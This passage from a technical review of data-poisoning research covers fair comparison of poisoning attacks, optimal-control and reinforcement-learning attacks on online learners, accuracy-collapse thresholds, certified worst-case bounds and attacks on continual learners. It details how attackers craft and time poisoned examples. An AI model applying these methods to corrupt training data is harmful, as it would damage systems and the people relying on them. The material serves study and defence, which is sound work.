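When training with plain stochastic gradient descent diverged at 1% poison, accuracy fell to chance level. Bouaziz and colleagues tried three kinds of harmful gradient, and only one had this effect at 1%. The other two slowed training slightly at most. The Adam optimizer largely withstood the poisoned images, but an attacker who could submit gradients directly still reduced accuracy to chance with 1% poison. Requiring the poisoned images to resemble real ones weakened the image attack further, and early stopping limited its effects.

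The attacker in these experiments knows the current parameters, the optimizer and the rule for combining gradients, and has a separate sample of similar data, but doesn't see the clean examples in the batch. The largest advantage is being able to respond at every step. Over the 50 epochs, poisoning 1% of every batch lets the attacker add about half as many new images as the clean training set contains. An attacker limited to a fixed set, 1% the size of the clean one, has to choose every image before training starts and can't correct them when the model moves in an unexpected direction.

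For this reason, the chance-level result doesn't show that gradient inversion is better than metagradient descent, which has to work with a fixed dataset. Bouaziz and colleagues gave the attacker this access to compare poisoned data with directly submitted gradients on equal terms. They call the threat model impractical for now.

### What a fair comparison fixes

Differences in experimental setup can easily matter more than differences between methods. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) reproduced four targeted and backdoor attacks in roughly their original settings, then changed one part of the setup at a time. One attack, feature collision, makes poisoned images resemble the target image in the network's internal features. Its success rate fell from 92% to 51% when the victim used common data augmentation, and another attack's fell from 88%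 to 19%. A third attack's success rate fell from 69% to 18% when the victim was a ResNet-18.

Schwarzschild and colleagues found that poisoning the same percentage of the training data can give very different success rates on datasets of different sizes, so a comparison of attacks should fix the number of clean points as well as the number of poisoned ones. It should also fix whether the attacker adds or replaces points, whether the attacker can change labels, and how often the attacker can supply new data.

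Attacks should be compared under the same limits on valid data. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested four attacks, some of which were supposed to leave images looking natural but visibly distorted them. All four became less effective when no pixel could change by more than 8 on the 0–255 scale. Engstrom and colleagues found that Gradient Canceling did much less damage in their tests than in the original ones, and they also attribute the difference to pixel limits.

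Attacks should be compared with the same knowledge of the training data, architecture and test set, and the victim should train from new random parameters over several seeds. Retraining matters for attacks such as feature collision, which was designed for fine-tuning, where the network's features barely change. On a benchmark that trained networks from scratch, with 1% poison and the same pixel limit, feature collision succeeded in 0% to 3% of trials, depending on the architecture. Gradient matching succeeded in 45% of trials on ResNet-18 but only 8% on VGG11, which was not the architecture used to design the poison.

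Compute is harder to equalize, because a faster attack can use the time it saves to try more candidates. Geiping and colleagues ran their attack from eight random starts and kept the poison with the best alignment. In the time the bilevel attack took on the frogs and ships, Beta Poisoning could have produced almost 1,900 poisoned sets. An attacker could then train a model on each and keep the most damaging set, though those training runs would take additional compute. A comparison at equal compute should allow this kind of selection.

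An evaluation should also include a simple attack that someone has tried to make strong. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) is a useful starting point because it tests label flipping at several poisoning rates on three standard classifiers under one protocol. But random flips are a weak baseline, and Cinà and colleagues note in the survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* that they can be far from the best choice of flips.

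By these standards, the best evidence that solving the bilevel problem is worth the computation is the test by Engstrom and colleagues, in which metagradient descent did far more damage than Gradient Canceling with the same budget and pixel limits. However, metagradient descent could also change the labels, and the test did not include a tuned label-flipping attack. For small linear classifiers and large budgets, the evidence favours trying the nine-second attack first.

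## Poisoning a learner that trains on a data stream

Some learners update their model after every new example and then discard the example, instead of training on a fixed dataset. A spam filter or a tool that predicts stock prices may work this way. The attacker's problem then contains a known update rule, which the learner applies once per example, in place of a minimization over the model's parameters. The model therefore depends on the order of the data as well as their content.

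### Training as a system to control

Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning*, treats this as optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system that changes over time. The state is the current model $w_t$, and the control is the training example $u_t$ that the attacker supplies at step $t$. The learner's update rule $f$ provides the dynamics. A running cost $g_t$ measures the attacker's effort at each step, such as the distance between $u_t$ and the clean example. A terminal cost $g_T$ measures how far the final model falls short of the attacker's goal. Over $T$ steps the attacker solves

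$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{T-1}} \; g_T(w_T) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} g_t(w_t, u_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_{t+1} = f(w_t, u_t), \quad u_t \in \mathcal{U}_t,$$

where $\mathcal{U}_t$ contains the examples the attacker may use. If $T=1$ and the only control is a whole training set, $f$ is a complete training run. The formula then reduces to the bilevel problem, in the risk-plus-effort form from machine teaching.

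For a small example, take a learner that estimates the mean of a stream by moving halfway toward each new input:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + 0.5\,(u_t - w_t).$$

The learner starts at 0, both clean inputs are 0, and the attacker wants $w_2=1$. The terminal cost is $\tfrac12(w_2-1)^2$, and the running cost is half of $u_t^2$ times an effort weight of 0.1. Two updates give $w_2 = 0.25u_0 + 0.5u_1$, and setting the derivatives of the total cost to zero gives

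$$0.1\,u_0 = 0.25\,(1-w_2), \qquad 0.1\,u_1 = 0.5\,(1-w_2).$$

The best inputs are therefore $u_0=0.606$ and $u_1=1.212$, and the final model is $w_2=0.758$. The later input is larger because the second update halves the effect of the first. If the learner instead computed the mean of both inputs, it would weigh them equally, and the attacker would submit 0.833 twice. The halving also weakens the attack after it ends, and ten clean inputs after the attack would bring $w$ below 0.001.

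The attacker can also compute the best second input, $u_1 = 1.43 - 0.71w_1$, for any value of $w_1$. A rule like this, which maps states to controls, is called a policy. If something unexpected moved $w_1$ from 0.303 to 0.6, the policy would lower the second input to 1.0, while a sequence fixed in advance would still supply 1.212.

In *An Optimal Control Approach to Sequential Machine Teaching*, Lessard, Zhang and Zhu (2018) looked for the shortest sequence of examples that takes a linear regression from one set of parameters to another. The learner takes one gradient step per example, with a learning rate of 0.01. Each example's feature vector has length at most 1, and its response lies between −1 and 1. The optimized sequence took the parameters from $(0,1)$ to $(1,0)$ in 151 examples, compared with 219 for a greedy teacher, which always picks the example that brings the model closest to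 the target.

The greedy teacher fails because one step can shorten the parameter vector quickly but can raise its squared length by only about 0.005. Greedy steps shorten the vector early on, and the teacher then has to lengthen it again. In the most extreme test, the greedy teacher used 10,581 examples where 346 were enough. (The paper lists the start as $(0,8)$ and the target as $(16,0)$, but at 0.005 per step that journey would take about 38,000 examples, so the two lengths are probably swapped.)

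Lessard and Zhang's group also proved that, in the limit of small steps, some shortest path always lies in a two-dimensional plane, regardless of how many parameters the model has, which makes the search much easier. But the method produces a fixed sequence rather than a policy, so small numerical errors build up as the learner follows it.

### Attacking a known stream

Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, assume the attacker knows the whole stream in advance, including its order, and can alter up to $K$ examples. A semi-online attacker cares only about the final model, the one deployed after training. A fully online attacker cares about the total damage across all the models produced during training, because the learner uses each one as it goes.

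Changing the attacker's objective can reverse which input is larger. If the attacker in the small example wants both $w_1$ and $w_2$ to be close to 1, and weights the two deviations equally, the best inputs become 1.553 and 0.874. The first input is now larger because it affects both models.

Wang and Chaudhuri's learner is a logistic regression that takes one gradient step per example. It never reaches a minimum, so they compute the attacker's gradient by unrolling, which takes about $Td^2$ operations for $d$ features. An attacker that maximizes the loss on validation data can get stuck at a poor local maximum, where the classifier always gives the same answer. To avoid this, they have the attacker minimize the loss on the same data with inverted labels.

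The attacker still has to decide which examples to alter. There are about $10^{55}$ ways to choose 40 positions in a stream of 400, so Wang and Chaudhuri tried three restricted searches:

- The incremental attack repeatedly adjusts whichever example has the largest gradient.
- The interval attack alters $K$ consecutive examples and tries different starting points.
- The teach-and-reinforce attack alters a block at the beginning and then evenly spaced examples through the rest of the stream.

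They tested the attacks on synthetic data, handwritten digits, pictures of footwear and Spambase, using streams of 400 examples with features confined to the range from −1 to 1. The incremental and interval attacks were generally the most effective against the final model, and teach-and-reinforce was the most effective against the whole run. Except on the synthetic data, the online attacks were highly effective and beat both label flipping and an offline attack that inserted its points at random positions in the stream. The offline attack used the SVM method of Biggio and colleagues, so ignoring the order of the data may not be the only reason it lost.

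When the learning rate was constant or fell slowly, attacks on the final model concentrated on the end of the stream. When it fell in proportion to $1/t$, they concentrated on the beginning, and the learner was more vulnerable. Similarly, reducing the second step size in the small example from 0.5 to 0.1 gives $w_2 = 0.45u_0 + 0.1u_1$, so the first input has 4.5 times the weight of the second. Wang and Chaudhuri recommend methods in which no model depends heavily on a few examples, such as averaging the models from the second half of the stream, but they didn't test this defence.

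### When the attacker can't see the future

An attacker who intercepts a live stream has to alter each example before seeing the next one and can't change it later. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) models this as a stochastic control problem. The environment draws clean examples independently from a fixed distribution unknown to the attacker. The state now includes the incoming clean example as well as the model. The attacker seeks a policy that minimizes the expected total cost, where each step's cost combines the model's distance from the attacker's goal with the size of the alteration. A discount factor $\gamma$ gives later steps less weight.

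The first attack uses model predictive control. The attacker samples a plausible sequence of future examples from those seen so far, plans alterations for the next $h$ steps, and carries out only the first. When the next clean example arrives, the attacker plans again. Planning requires a formula for the learner's update rule.

Their second attack uses reinforcement learning, in which the attacker learns a policy by trial and error. One network outputs an alteration for each state, and another estimates how well that alteration will serve the attacker's objective over time. This attacker doesn't need to know the update rule but must be able to try out alterations and see how the model changes. In the experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained the policy once, using 1,000 examples from before the attack, and then left it fixed.

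They also bound the cost of not knowing the data distribution. If the attacker's estimate differs from the true distribution by at most $\Delta$ (the total absolute difference in probability), and no step costs more than $C_{\max}$, then planning with the estimate adds at most

$$\frac{\gamma\, C_{\max}\, \Delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

to the expected total cost. For clean data drawn from a finite set, $\Delta$ shrinks like one over the square root of the number of observations. At $\gamma=0.99$, which the experiments used, the bound is $9{,}900\,C_{\max}\Delta$. No policy can cost more than $100\,C_{\max}$ in total, so the bound is informative only if $\Delta$ is below about 0.01. By the paper's own formula, guaranteeing such accuracy would take more than 13,000 observations for each distinct data point. The theorem therefore shows that the gap closes as the attacker gathers data, but it doesn't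 explain why the attacks did well with so few.

The first experiment used a clustering algorithm whose two centres would normally settle at −1 and 1, while the attacker wanted them at −3 and 3. These are the total costs over 500 steps:

| Attacker | Total cost |
|---|---|
| No attack | 3,643 |
| Greedy | 3,372 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,267 |
| Model predictive control | 1,265 |
| Clairvoyant (knows the whole stream) | 1,256 |

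The planning attacker therefore did less than 1% worse than it would have done had it known the future data. Both successful attackers made large alterations at first to move the centres quickly, then small ones to hold them in place. The greedy attacker avoided large early alterations and never moved the centres far.

On ten real data streams, planning matched the clairvoyant attacker in all seven cases where it looked 80 steps ahead. In the other three, Zhang and colleagues could compute only 20 steps ahead, and reinforcement learning did better than planning. Each attack had up to 24 hours to compute 300 alterations, which would be too slow for many live streams. The attacker could alter every example and aimed for randomly chosen target models, so the results don't show how much accuracy an attacker could destroy by altering a few percent of the stream.

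### A threshold in attack strength

Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, studied how the outcome depends on the attacker's willingness to alter data. In their setup, a teacher model supplies clean labels, a student with the same architecture learns from them, and the attacker wants the student to learn a third function, the target. The attacker replaces each clean label $y$ with

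$$(1-a)\,y + a\,y^*,$$

where $y^*$ is the target's label and $a$ is the control. The cost of altering labels is proportional to $Ca^2$, so a small $C$ means a strong attack.

For a linear student and very large batches, the best attack eventually moves the student a fraction

$$d = \frac{1}{1+C}$$

of the way from the teacher to the target. The mean-estimation example follows the same formula. If the attack continues indefinitely with an effort weight of 0.1, the best level at which to hold $w$ is $1/1.1$, or 0.909.

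Now suppose the target gives the opposite label for every input. The student's parameters end up at $1-2d$ times the teacher's. If $d$ is below one half, they are smaller than the teacher's but point the same way, so every prediction is still correct. If $d$ is above one half, every prediction is wrong. Accuracy therefore falls from 100% to zero as $C$ passes 1, and a defender who monitored only accuracy would get no warning before the drop.

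Small batches help the attacker. For a greedy attack with $P$ examples per batch, the average student reaches $d = 1/(1 + CP/(P+2))$. At $C=1$ this is 0.75 for single examples and 0.55 for batches of ten. The attacker must use one value of $a$ for all the labels in a batch, so it can tailor the alteration to a particular input only when the batch is a single example. Small batches also make the student fluctuate, which smooths the otherwise sudden drop in accuracy.

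If the attacker can alter only a fraction $\rho$ of the labels in each large batch, $C$ in the formula becomes $C/\rho$. An attacker who can alter 10% of the labels crosses the threshold only if $C$ is below 0.1 and $a$ exceeds 5. An $a$ that large puts the altered labels far outside the range between clean and target labels. If labels had to stay within that range, $d$ could never exceed $\rho$, and an attacker with access to less than half of the labels could not cause the collapse.

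Greedy attacks can succeed here despite the earlier results because "greedy" refers to different strategies. In Zhang and colleagues' logistic regression tests, the current alteration affects only later models, so an attacker who minimized only the current cost would alter nothing. Margiotta and colleagues' greedy attacker also includes the next model's cost, multiplied by a weight that stands in for all later models. In the mean-estimation example, a greedy attacker with a weight of 1 holds $w$ at 0.833, while one with a weight of 2 reaches the optimal 0.909. The right weight is one over the step size, and the analysis of linear students gives an equivalent rule. In simulations with linear models and single-layer networks, this attack's cost was only slightly higher than a clairvoyant attack's.

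Margiotta and colleagues also tested greedy attacks on images, with a trained network supplying the clean labels. They attacked logistic regression and a small convolutional network on handwritten ones and sevens. For cats and dogs, they used two larger pretrained networks and trained only the last layer of each. In every case, accuracy collapsed once the attack was strong enough, though the results for the small convolutional network come from single runs. None of the learners had a defence, and the attacker could alter every label.

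### Bounds on any adaptive attacker

Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, derive upper limits on the damage from attackers who see the current model before choosing each point. They assume that each incoming point comes from the attacker with a fixed probability, which is the poison's expected share of the whole stream. For any suitable function $\lambda$ of the model, the long-run average loss is at most

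$$\sup_{w,\,u} \; \Big\{ \ell(w) + \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda(w')\big] - \lambda(w) \Big\},$$

where $w'$ is the model after the next update, $u$ is the attacker's point, and $\ell$ is the loss that the attacker wants to raise. The bound holds because the $\lambda$ terms cancel over a long run, since each step's $\lambda(w')$ becomes the next step's $\lambda(w)$.

Suppose the attacker in the mean-estimation example controls 10% of the inputs, can choose any value from −1 to 1, and wants to maximize $w^2$. With $\lambda(w) = 1.57w^2$, the bound is 0.048. The best attack submits 1 at every opportunity and achieves 0.040, so the bound is 20% too high, but it holds for every attack strategy.

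Bose and colleagues use convex optimization to find good choices of $\lambda$ for mean estimation and linear classifiers. They compute certificates for image classification with 1–5% poison and for a simple model that rates chatbot answers. They also use the certificates to choose learning rates and regularization weights that limit the worst case. The method does not yet work for deep networks.

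### Learning one task after another

In continual learning, the stream is a sequence of tasks, and the learner must learn each new one while staying accurate on the old ones. Neural networks tend to forget earlier tasks, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Common remedies penalize changes to the parameters or replay old examples alongside the new ones.

Future data are even harder for an attacker to predict in continual learning, because later tasks may not resemble earlier ones. Kang, Shi and Zhang (2023), in *Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting*, point out that an attacker can't differentiate through training on tasks that don't exist yet. Their attack instead targets learners that use a generative model to replay old data. The attacker adds a faint trigger, different for each image, to some training images and gives them wrong labels. The classifier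 associates the wrong labels with the triggers, so it still does well on clean images. The generative model later reproduces the images and their wrong labels but loses most of the triggers. The learner then trains on these effectively mislabelled images and forgets the original task.

In *Catastrophic Learning*, Kluss and Bunzel (2026) attack future tasks instead of past ones. In their simplest attack, the learner sees handwritten twos labelled "nine" before any real nines arrive, which makes the nines harder to learn later. The attacker needs to know only one future label. More elaborate versions need access to the model. They alter images so that the network represents two classes as too similar, or so that learning a class would require larger parameter changes than the learner's protection against forgetting allows. In 4,480 simulations on two image datasets, they found that three continual-learning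 methods were highly vulnerable.

Zhao and colleagues describe continual learners as more resistant to traditional poisoning than models trained on a fixed dataset. The theory suggests that this depends on how often the attacker alters the data. If a learner averages all $T$ of its inputs, an attacker who shifts $K$ of them by $s$ moves the average by $Ks/T$. This error fades over time if $K$ is a fixed number but persists if $K$ is a fixed share of the stream.

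*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) proves results of this kind for learners that penalize parameter changes. If the attacker poisons a fixed share of the tasks, no such learner can guarantee convergence in general against consistent shifts in the data, even bounded ones, or against random noise of unlimited size. If the attacker poisons only a fixed number $K$ of the $T$ tasks, a defender can compare consecutive updates and discard the last two when they disagree too much. For linear regression, the expected squared error then falls at a rate of $K^2/T$. The averaging example helps explain this rate. To avoid false alarms over $T$ tasks, the defender's threshold has to grow like $\sqrt{T}$, so each undetected shift can be of order $\sqrt{T}$. Averaging $K$ such shifts over $T$ tasks gives a squared error of order $(K\sqrt{T}/T)^2 = K^2/T$.

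In tests with 10 poisoned tasks out of 100, the defence detected every attack on two image datasets. The tests used only one stream length, so they don't show what would happen if a tenth of the tasks were still poisoned in a longer stream. Of two remedies for forgetting, replaying clean old examples withstood occasional shifts better than penalizing parameter changes, but it did significantly worse when the attacker frequently added noise to the data.
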